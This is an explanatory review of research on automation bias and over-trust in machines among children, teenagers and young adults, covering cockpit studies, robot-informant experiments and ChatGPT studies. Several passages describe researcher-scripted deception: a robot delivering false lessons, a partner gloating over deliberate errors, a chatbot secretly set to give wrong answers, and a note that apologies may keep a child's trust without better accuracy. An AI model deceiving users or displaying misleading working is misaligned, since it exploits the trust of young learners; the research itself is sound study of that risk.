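# Over-trust in automated systems among young users, and the role of missing experience of oversight

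## What automation bias and over-trust mean

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. For example, a student might copy a wrong date from a chatbot into her essay even though the textbook open beside her has the right one. Psychologists began studying this tendency in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and much of what they have learned comes from pilots, doctors and university students. It is a separate question whether children (under 13), teenagers (13 to 17) and young adults (18 to 25) show it more than older people and, if so, why. One possible reason is missing experience. Someone who has never done a task unaided, seen the system fail, or encountered an explanation or a human check has nothing to compare the system with. To test this idea, researchers must distinguish between what a person believes about a machine,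 what the person does with its answers, and how often the machine is right.

### Trust and reliance

Suppose a sixteen-year-old student asks a chatbot what year the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, and she copies its answer, 1658, when the correct year is 1648. She has relied on the chatbot. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output, whatever the user believes about it. Trust is a belief or attitude about how dependable the system is, and the copied date is little evidence of hers. She may think the chatbot is practically never wrong, or she may think it is mediocre but have only ten minutes left before the deadline. A classmate could trust the same chatbot far more and still look the date up because his teacher deducts marks for wrong dates.

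*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) suggested that people's misuse and disuse of automation may depend on attitudes such as trust. But people also follow systems they think poorly of. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies, including one by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated an AI's diagnostic advice as lower in quality but relied on it anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable for predicting how a person would behave, but still preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. A student who expects no blame for errors made by the school's own software has a similar reason to rely on it.

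Over-trust is believing a system is more reliable than it is. If a chatbot gets 80 of every 100 history dates right and a student thinks it gets 95 right, she over-trusts it. If she thinks it gets 80 right, her trust is well calibrated, meaning it matches the system's actual reliability. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and it can occur without over-trust. A student who knows a chatbot is right 98 times in 100 and never checks it will still copy two wrong dates in every hundred. She has decided that avoiding two errors isn't worth looking up a hundred dates in the textbook, which may be a reasonable choice.

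### From the cockpit to the laboratory

The concept of automation bias comes from Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators, who worked with NASA on flight automation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early experiment by Mosier's group in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In 1998 the group defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut).

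The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as the pilots did with the checklist and the student did with 1658. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The student makes one when her spelling checker passes over "their" where she meant "there" and she hands the essay in.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the subjects as 80 student volunteers in two groups. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in detail.

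Each undergraduate flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft aligned with a moving target, the task that required the most steady attention. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid, which displayed messages in one corner of the screen announcing events and recommending responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that all the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong directions for six others.

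Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Wrong directions from the aid caused more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen every time. All six were followed by 23.1% of students, and only one student followed none.

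In a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, the students estimated the aid's reliability at 81 or 82%, but it was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct directions. On average, they trusted the aid less than its reliability warranted and still followed about two thirds of its wrong directions, which is over-reliance without over-trust. Students who estimated that the aid gave more faulty directions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), although Skitka describes the opposite relation in her text from the one in her table. Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

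On average, the students handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly with the aid and 83.68 without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, the figures were 83.03 and 71.85, which leaves 5.64 and 11.83 for the twelve events where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but in Skitka's figures this is true only of the twelve failures. Whether to install the aid therefore depends on how much rare failures matter compared with average performance.

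### Complacency and attention

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. In a much-cited 2010 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated it as closely linked to automation bias. They described both, as quoted by Jovchevski and colleagues, as conscious or unconscious responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system", and said both work through attention.

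In Skitka's flight task, a student whose aid had been right on event after event would keep her eyes on the joystick task, for which she has no help. If the aid then fails to signal an event, she misses it because she isn't watching the gauge, which is an omission error. She makes a commission error if the aid gives a wrong direction and she presses the button without checking. She may also look at the gauge but fail to take in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that there was little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give the contrary reading too little weight or never properly register it.

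They also noted that the bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of merely supporting the user's analysis, and when it does not show how confident it is in each case. A chatbot that returns a finished answer in an even tone seems to meet both conditions. They listed competing tasks as another condition, but the bias can occur without them. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it in people doing a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace. The cause there was the difficulty of verifying the machine's output. This is closer to the situation of a student at a desk, who has no second task but may still find that checking an answer takes as much work as producing it.

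Parasuraman and Manzey measured complacency by whether people detected malfunctions less well under automation than under manual control, which is a looser standard than the definition above. If a spelling checker catches 999 errors in 1,000, a student who stops proofreading will miss slightly more errors than one who reads every line by hand. Her detection is poorer, but she may be checking as much as the program's reliability warrants. Whether she is complacent also depends on how much harm a missed error would do and how else she could use the time proofreading takes.

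Usage also varies between research groups. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably. The policy brief *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias simply as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The choice of definition affects the measured rate, since Skitka's students erred on 65% of the aid's failures if only wrong directions count, but on 53% if missed events count too.

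### Weak and strong automation bias

Mosier and Skitka saw automation bias as a way of saving effort, while Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it to over-trust. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that each explanation fits a different kind of case. In weak automation bias, the user follows the machine without checking readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the user knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway.

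The student who copied 1658 next to an open textbook is a weak case of over-trust. In a strong case, she solves 3x + 7 = 22, gets x = 5, and confirms it by putting 5 back into the equation, but changes her answer to 6 when the chatbot gives x = 6. Telling her to check would have fixed the essay, but it doesn't help with the equation because she has already checked.

One difficulty in applying the distinction to a classroom is the word "accessible". Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if the person could recognise it as contradictory, given full effort and the expertise appropriate to the role. The open textbook meets this test, but a textbook in a locked library ten minutes before the deadline does not, and copying the date would then be a plain error rather than automation bias. It is less clear how the definition applies to a ten-year-old who meets the equation without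 having learned that a solution can be checked by putting it back in. Everything she needs is on the page, but she cannot see that it contradicts the chatbot. Training and a licence settle what expertise a pilot's role demands, whereas a pupil is still expected to be acquiring hers. A child with no skill of her own could follow every wrong answer a machine gives, and so over-rely on it completely, without neglecting any evidence within her reach.

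The strong kind raises a different doubt. A reviewer suggested to Jovchevski and colleagues that people who abandon their own answer may be acting sensibly. If the student never tested her solution, gets half her equations wrong, and has seen the chatbot get them right for weeks, then deferring to it is reasonable, and it is odd to call that a bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on how well the system actually performs, not on the user's self-confidence. But by that standard, someone who defers to a system that usually does better than she does is well calibrated, even when it errs. Their second reply is stronger. They imagine a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy, then defers to an AI's high-risk label although he knows that the system's data contain too few people with this applicant's kind of irregular income. His low confidence does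 not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. Strong bias is clearest when the user knows where the system is likely to fail, as the officer does, or has a test that settles the matter, as the student did when she put 5 back into the equation.

Experiments offer some support for both kinds. In a 2017 study by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong computer advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. The study attributes the commission errors partly to students looking at less of the information that could have exposed the advice as wrong, which is the weak pattern.

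Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues as evidence of the strong pattern. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they gave up their own assessment for the AI's. The change improved 29 of these estimates and worsened 38. This weakens the defence that deferring was rational, though a difference of nine cases is weak evidence. The 38 worsened estimates are 7% of all assisted estimates, right and wrong together, so this rate is not comparable with the 65% for Skitka's students.

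Klingbeil and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect in 2024, with a game in which players saw a stranger's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with them. Among players who had judged the stranger very likely to refuse cooperation, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Some players therefore abandoned their own judgment to follow what they were told was an AI. But that judgment was only a guess about what the stranger would do, and overriding a guess is less serious than overriding a solution they had worked out.

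### Causes other than over-trust

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies, with 19,774 participants in total, and concluded that trust alone does not fully account for automation bias. In one study of 223 dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. Romeo and Conti also point to workload, task complexity, the effort of verification, the user's expertise and the order in which advice arrives. These findings suggest that lowering people's opinion of the machine would not be enough to prevent automation bias.

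In experiments by Agudo and colleagues on judging a defendant's guilt, people who saw an AI's assessment before making their own judgment were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong than people who saw the same assessment afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people select job candidates with an AI's help, and those who reviewed its recommendations more thoroughly decided more accurately.

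Expertise partly protects people from automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists an AI's reading of mammograms. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The most experienced were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist a wrong reading, but they were still wrong more often than right.

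Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Participants accepted advice that matched what they already thought and discounted the rest. This is confirmation bias, which is not specific to automation. In one of the three, Dutch participants were more willing to follow an algorithm's low score for a teacher when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Romeo and Conti object that these studies leave out people who follow wrong advice reluctantly, like Gaube's radiologists. This objection is weak, because evidence that radiologists give in to advice they dislike does not show that police officers, the subjects of another of the three studies, do the same.

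The review's evidence comes mostly from adults at work. Its search terms included "professional", and 11 of its 35 studies were from healthcare. Pupils also face deadlines and tedious checking, so those causes apply to them too, but they are unlikely to have the protection that came from years of practice.

### Measuring over-reliance

The most common measure in the studies in the review is agreement with wrong recommendations. The over-reliance rate is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that the user follows. It is easy to confuse with the user's overall performance, but the two can differ widely, as a constructed example shows.

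An AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. User A follows every answer. User B follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. She rejects the other 12 wrong answers and finds the correct answer to half of those questions.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Wrong answers followed, of 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0 | 6 |
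| Score, of 100 | 80 | 82 |
| Over-reliance rate | 100% | 40% |

A teacher who saw only the scores would think these two students were much the same. One never checked anything, while the other caught most of the AI's mistakes but also rejected four correct answers. Rejecting correct answers is under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, and a study that counts only how often students follow wrong answers will not detect it.

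The score depends on more than checking. Write R and W for the number of right and wrong answers the AI gives, f for the share of right answers the user follows, o for the over-reliance rate, and c for the share of rejected wrong answers that the user manages to correct. If every right answer that the user rejects ends up wrong, then

score = R × f + W × (1 − o) × c

For B this is 80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 76 + 6 = 82. Suspicion of a machine helps only someone who can do the task. If B had been able to correct only four of the twelve errors, she would have scored 80, no better than A despite all her checking. If she had corrected all twelve, she would have scored 88.

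The ranking reverses when the AI is more accurate. If it is right 95 times in 100, A, who never checks, scores 95, while B, who checks the same way as before, scores about 92. As systems improve, a student who checks imperfectly can do worse on the average test than one who never checks, but still do far better on the questions the system gets wrong.

Some studies count how often people switch from their own answer to the machine's. Others calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the machine's, as a share of the gap between the two. A student who guesses 40, sees 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 0.75. Both measures need a first answer given without help, so neither works for students who never formed one. Switching to the machine's answer, or moving towards it, counts as over-reliance only if the advice was wrong.

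The over-reliance rate is also an imperfect measure, because it includes people who would have made the same mistake without the machine, as a quarter of Mosier's pilots did with the traditional checklist. If ten-year-olds follow 60% of a chatbot's wrong answers and adults follow 40%, the children may be more trusting, or they may know less about the questions. To tell which, researchers need a second group of the same age to answer the same questions without the chatbot.

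## How children and teenagers respond to wrong answers from machines

Researchers can limit the effect of differences in young children's knowledge by asking about things that no child could know. In a selective-trust task, a child first watches two informants name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. Both then give different made-up names to an object the child has never seen, and the child decides who is right. The Psychologist describes a version with two robots that differed only in colour. One correctly named things like a hairbrush and a teddy bear, and the other got every name wrong. When one robot then called a strange object a "gobi" and the other a "danu", the child had little basis for choosing except which robot had been right before.

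### Choosing between a person and a machine

Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a human and a robot naming objects. In one version both named the familiar objects correctly, and in the others only one of them did. The children preferred the new words given by whichever one had been right, and leaned towards the robot when both had been right. They tended to think the human's mistakes were deliberate, but not the robot's. A robot's mistakes did not necessarily put the children off its company, so a young child may be happy to play with a robot without believing what it says.

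This selectiveness seems to develop between the ages of three and five. Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, summarises a study in which five-year-olds preferred learning from a competent robot to learning from an incompetent human, while three-year-olds had no preference. The New Daily (2023) appears to describe the same study, in which a woman gave silly names to familiar objects and a robot named them correctly. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the humanoid robot with a small truck-shaped one. But the robot was always right, so the results concern how children respond to an unreliable adult.

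In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) showed 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 either a robot or an adult who named familiar objects correctly or incorrectly, then measured whether the children accepted that informant's names for new objects. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. The older children distrusted inaccurate robots and inaccurate adults about equally. The younger ones were more willing to learn from an inaccurate adult than from an inaccurate robot, as Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* also reports, so misplaced trust at this age was mostly in people. However, the children took part in 2017 and 2018, and a three-year-old today may have much more experience of talking machines.

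Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri may have an advantage over an unfamiliar robot. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 310 American children aged 4 to 6 in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*. In the first of two experiments, 143 of the children heard two answers to each question, such as how fish breathe underwater. One answer was attributed to a voice assistant and the other to "a child just like you". One explained that fish take in water through their gills, while the other was circular, saying only that fish breathe under the water and do not live on land. For half the children, the assistant gave the real explanations, and for the other half, the peer did.

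On the first question, significantly more children chose the assistant's answer than the peer's. Those who chose the assistant's answer were no more likely to have heard it give the real explanation than the circular one. In the second experiment, children also preferred the assistant to a classroom teacher. The experimenter read all the answers aloud, so the children were responding to the name of the source and not to a machine's voice. However, a circular answer is unhelpful rather than false, and the experimenter asked the children which answer they liked. They may not have taken that to mean which answer was true.

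### When a reliable partner starts making mistakes

Children usually get many right answers from a chatbot before they get a wrong one. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) reproduced this sequence in a word game that 168 children aged 4 to 7 played over a video call. In each of eight rounds, the child saw an unfamiliar object and three made-up names for it, such as "blap", "lorp" and "tunk". A partner on video, either a humanoid robot or a young woman, chose a name, and then the child chose one and learned which was right.

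The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, the partner admitted it, admitted it and apologised, or gloated about having given the wrong name on purpose. A separate group of 168 adults (average age 34) played the same game. The table gives the share of players who chose the name the partner gave, with ranges covering the different partners and reactions. Someone choosing at random would agree with the partner a third of the time.

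| Round | Partner's mistakes so far | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| 6 | One | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | Two | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8 | Three | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Most children overlooked one mistake but not two. They lost trust in the robot about as fast as in the woman, and in rounds 7 and 8 they trusted the woman who gloated least. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, likewise found that preschool and school-age children gained, lost and regained trust in much the same way whether they played in person with a human or a robot.

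The children aged 6 and 7 were more suspicious than the adults. Flanagan and colleagues compared the share of rounds in which each player followed the partner up to round 5 with the share afterwards. On average, the share fell by 45 percentage points among the 6- and 7-year-olds and by 33 among the adults, while the change among the 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ reliably from that in either group. The difference between the older children and the adults is small, and may partly reflect how they were tested. An experimenter told the children aloud after each round whether the partner had been right, whereas the adults played alone and read the same words on a screen.

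Older children were also less likely than younger ones to follow the partner while it was still right. They responded better to an apology from the robot than to the same apology from the woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children of this age may take a person's apology as politeness but a machine's as sincere. If so, a chatbot that apologises whenever a child corrects it could keep the child's trust without becoming more accurate.

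In this game, a buzzer and a red cross marked every wrong choice. A child using a chatbot for homework seldom gets such a signal and has to notice the mistake herself. In an experiment that Vollmer and colleagues published in 2018, school-age children could see the mistake by looking. They did a simple visual task alongside several robots, which all gave the same wrong answer. According to Science News' *Children may be especially vulnerable to peer pressure from robots*, the children tended to repeat the robots' answer, while adults appeared able to resist.

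Repeating the group's wrong answer resembles strong automation bias, since the children could see the contrary evidence. But a child may repeat it only to fit in, without believing it. A pupil alone with a chatbot faces no such group, so the result is weak evidence that she would give up her own correct answer.

### Middle-school girls judging ChatGPT

Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, tested whether girls could spot mistakes in real ChatGPT output. They ran workshops for 26 girls from American middle schools, where pupils are usually 11 to 14. Fourteen attended a 45-minute session at a Saturday science event, and the other 12 attended a 90-minute session in an after-school programme where they had already taken computing workshops. All the girls had heard of artificial intelligence, but only ten had heard of ChatGPT.

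The researchers first introduced ChatGPT and showed the girls two lists of gift ideas it had produced, one for girls and one for boys, as an example of possible bias. They then showed five questions with ChatGPT's answers. Each girl marked every answer on her own sheet as correct, incorrect or unsure, and gave a reason. Two answers were right. The three wrong ones were a product for 32,874 × 34,918, a list of seven papers on machine learning, and four steps for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The table shows how many girls thought each wrong answer was correct.

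| Wrong answer | Saturday event | After-school programme | All girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 36% | 67% | 51% |
| List of papers | 58% | 50% | 55% |
| Google Docs steps | 79% | 67% | 73% |
| All three | 57% | 61% | 59% |

Overall, the girls judged wrong answers to be correct 59% of the time. The other 41% includes cases where they were unsure, so they identified an error less than 41% of the time.

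The girls' reasons show that they relied on two cues. Solyst and colleagues call the first aesthetic legitimacy, meaning that an answer looks correct. Girls accepted the Google Docs instructions because ChatGPT had numbered the steps, and one defended the list of papers by saying that "the answer shows dates and specific years". Missing years or jumbled steps might help to identify a careless human author, but such signs are little use with ChatGPT, which can set out a wrong answer as neatly as a right one.

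The second cue was perceived transparency, the impression that the program had shown how it reached its answer. ChatGPT displayed working for the multiplication, and one girl accepted the result because "it did the process of normal multiplication". But the working a chatbot displays may be unrelated to how it arrived at the number. Some girls also assumed that a computer could multiply correctly, and one said afterwards that she had thought there was no chance of ChatGPT getting a maths question wrong.

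The same working helped other girls find the error. At the Saturday event, some girls noticed something odd in the working and did the multiplication themselves, and others saw them and did the same. Most of the Saturday group marked the answer as wrong. In the after-school programme, very few girls tried the multiplication, and two thirds accepted the answer.

A girl who does the sum by long multiplication can find the error almost at once. She starts with the last digits, and 4 × 8 is 32, so the product must end in 2, but ChatGPT's answer was 1,147,010. That answer is also far too small, since even 30,000 × 30,000 is 900 million. These checks give her evidence that does not depend on how the answer looks or on what she thinks computers can do.

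She could not test the other two answers this way. She would have had to search for the papers and open Google Docs to check the instructions, but she had only a screenshot. The Saturday group, which did so well on the multiplication, accepted the Google Docs steps 79% of the time. These girls spotted ChatGPT's error on the one question they could work through themselves, but they were not generally more sceptical of it.

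The difference between the groups, 5 of 14 girls against 8 of 12, is still weak evidence that checking helps. The girls at the Saturday event copied each other, so one or two curious girls could have caused much of the difference. Also, nobody assigned some girls to do the sum and others to skip it.

The study has other limits. The adults in charge of the programmes were uneasy about using ChatGPT live, so the girls saw only screenshots of answers to questions the researchers had chosen. They could not ask ChatGPT to try again or give a source. They had also volunteered for science activities at a university and may have come from better-off families than most. No comparison group judged the same answers from a textbook or a teacher, so a girl who accepted the Google Docs steps may have trusted ChatGPT or may not have known how to add a line break. The girls also lost nothing by being wrong.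 They became more critical after learning the right answers, but the 59% figure is from before then.

### False lessons and vague answers at 14 and 15

In *Deception detection in educational AI* (Salem and Sumi, 2024), a robotic head with an animated face taught 22 students aged 14 and 15 at a public school in Hakodate, Japan. It gave ten short talks, eight of them designed to deceive. In one, the robot described Suriname as a cold country whose people eat penguins for dinner. In another, it said that people in Nagoya had acquired a gene that protects them from an allergy to sugarcane juice. After each talk, the students said whether they thought the robot was telling the truth and whether they believed it completely.

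Most of the students thought the robot was telling the truth, and all were surprised when the researchers revealed the deception. The 11 students who saw a realistic human face on the robot were more likely to believe it completely than the 11 who saw an anime face. The study had no comparison group that heard the same talks from a human teacher. A student who hears about penguins in Suriname during a session at school might assume that an adult has approved the lesson, whoever or whatever delivers it. Some of the deceptive talks also made few claims that students could disbelieve. In one, the robot asked for votes on whether people eating ice cream should have to buy one for a friend.

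An answer can also be poor because it is vague, even if it isn't false. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French students aged 14 and 15 an hour to work on six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5. Each problem came with a suggested question for ChatGPT, either precise or vague. The students judged the suggestion, then used it or wrote their own. They rated every answer and finished each problem by explaining the science in their own words.

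The researchers classed ChatGPT's answers as high-level if they gave a clear explanation that advanced understanding, and low-level if they were vague, circular or isolated facts. Students gave 75.9% of the high-level answers and 71.4% of the low-level ones one of the top two ratings on a three-point scale. Their average sensitivity was 0.07, on a measure where zero means a person cannot tell two categories apart.

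These figures may understate how discerning the students were. The middle rating meant that an answer gave general or incomplete information and did not fully help, which fairly describes a vague answer. A student who gave every vague answer the middle rating and every good one the top rating would have judged perfectly, but all her ratings would have counted as acceptance in the 71.4% figure.

The students' follow-up questions are better evidence. Each of the 63 students had six problems, and in at least 356 of these 378 cases the student stopped after ChatGPT's first answer. Only 22 of the 400 questions they sent were follow-ups, and these came from 14 students. Students explained the science correctly about half the time, although the researchers considered every problem solvable with good use of ChatGPT. Those who followed up on weak answers tended to do better. Lack of time may have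 contributed, since students had an hour, which allowed only ten minutes for each problem, including the ratings and the written explanation.

Even when students judged a suggested question to be poor, they used it 75.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% when they judged it good. This may have been less careless than it sounds, because they often had nothing much better to replace it with. The questions students wrote themselves got a high-level answer only 38.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the vague suggestions and 84.4% for the precise ones.

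Students who reported more confidence in their knowledge of a topic were worse at telling good answers from vague ones. Abdelghani and colleagues take this to mean that knowing the subject did not protect them. But they measured knowledge by asking students how confident they felt, and a fourteen-year-old who feels sure about a topic may know little about it. To settle this, they would have needed to test the students' knowledge before the session.

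Judgement may improve later in the teens. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children built chatbots, and researchers compared the children's trust in them with scores for design quality. Middle-school students trusted their chatbots more than the design warranted, while high-school students' trust matched the scores more closely. Some children judged a chatbot by whether it served its purpose rather than whether its answers were correct. However, the two age groups had different settings, schedules and lessons, so the researchers treat the comparison between them as exploratory.

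### Rejecting correct answers

Children also reject correct answers. In the first round of the word game, nearly four in ten chose a different name from their partner's, although the partner was correct. This lowered their scores, but it was not unreasonable, because they had no way of knowing that the partner was right.

*The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief from the Society for Research in Child Development, describes research on young people's thinking with AI as limited and draws on adult and college-age studies instead. The most detailed evidence on older students working with a chatbot comes from a university study, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025). It analysed 315 conversations that 182 college students had with ChatGPT-4 in autumn 2023 while answering quizzes in subjects such as mathematics, physics and economics.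 A fourteen-year-old might behave differently.

Students got the quiz question wrong after ignoring a correct and relevant answer from ChatGPT in 46 conversations, and after following a wrong answer in only 13. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was wrong in just 56 conversations, so the students had far fewer chances to follow a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Rates calculated from the study's counts suggest a different conclusion.

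| ChatGPT's answer | Conversations | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 81 (38%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 26 (46%) |
| Right but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 45 (96%) |

Students followed 54% of the wrong answers (the over-reliance rate) and rejected 38% of the right and relevant ones. They therefore followed right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 81 students who rejected a right answer, 35 still solved the problem themselves.

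The 54% may be too high because of how the researchers labelled the conversations. Another AI model did most of the labelling, after it had agreed with human experts in more than 85% of test cases, and the researchers counted ChatGPT as wrong whenever it contradicted itself. In one conversation it gave the value of (1536 − 16384)/24 first as −617 and then as −618.67, which is correct. A student who used the second figure would have got the question right but been counted as following a wrong answer. This may explain why 17 of the 30 students who followed wrong answers succeeded. Without those 17 conversations, the over-reliance rate would be 13 out of 39, or 33%, which is below the rate of rejecting right answers.

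Of the 131 conversations in which students followed a right answer from ChatGPT, 66 still ended with a wrong answer to the quiz. In one, a student asked how heat relates to entropy, and ChatGPT gave the correct formula, heat divided by temperature. The student divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because they had not converted the temperature from degrees Celsius to kelvin.

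## Whether young people over-trust more than adults

College students followed 54% of ChatGPT's wrong answers in the quizzes that Zheng and colleagues analysed, and the girls in the workshops run by Solyst and colleagues judged 59% of its wrong answers to be correct. These figures alone don't show that young people are more trusting than adults. That would take a comparison of the two groups, ideally on the same questions and with the same wrong answers.

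### How often adults follow a wrong chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people in three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

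A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside the puzzles, and participants could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 people who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

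Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they did not observe how closely participants scrutinized the answers. Across the three experiments, they classed a case as surrender whenever a participant consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer, which happened 73.2% of the time. This would include someone who had wrongly concluded that the ball costs 10 cents before the chatbot gave the same answer.

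The wrong answers also did less damage than the 79.8% rate of following them suggests. Having a wrong chatbot available lowered the share of puzzles solved by 14.3 percentage points, and participants opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was available. If it made no difference when left closed, there were about 27 fewer correct solutions for every 100 puzzles on which they opened it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People followed about 80 wrong answers on those 100 puzzles, so about 27 of the 80 replaced a correct solution. Most of the other 53 probably went to people who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

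In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback, but still followed more than half. Because the same people got both, the experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback made them more careful.

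People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave did not compare age groups, and they list age among the characteristics that future studies should examine. They recruited the first experiment's participants through a university-affiliated laboratory, so many may well have been students. Their 79.8% figure therefore describes adults in general at best, and partly reflects young adults.

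### Questions chosen because the AI fails

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, people were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of questions, while people who could ask an AI declined to answer 3%.

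Later experiments also scored accuracy. When participants had no money at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions, averaged across the three experiments that scored accuracy.

| Response | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27 | 9 |
| "I don't know" or no answer | 28 | 1 |
| Wrong | 45 | 90 |

Marcoccia and colleagues chose these questions because the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Few people describe such details in writing, so a language model trained mostly on online text has little information about them and tends to invent an answer. In all but the first experiment, participants saw one of three stored answers to each question. In one of these answers, Monica, the heroine of *Like a Cat on a Highway*, drives a Fiat 500, but her car is actually a Toyota Aygo.

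This choice largely explains the fall in accuracy, because anyone who copied the AI was almost certain to be wrong. At least one of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so copying every suggestion would have scored about 6%. In the experiment where the advice appeared automatically, participants with no money at stake scored 7%. The low score shows that people copied a great deal, but it doesn't measure how accurate chatbots usually are. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the one about Monica's car wrong but were often right on the other five. A participant who copied a chatbot that got those five right would have scored 83%, three times the average without AI.

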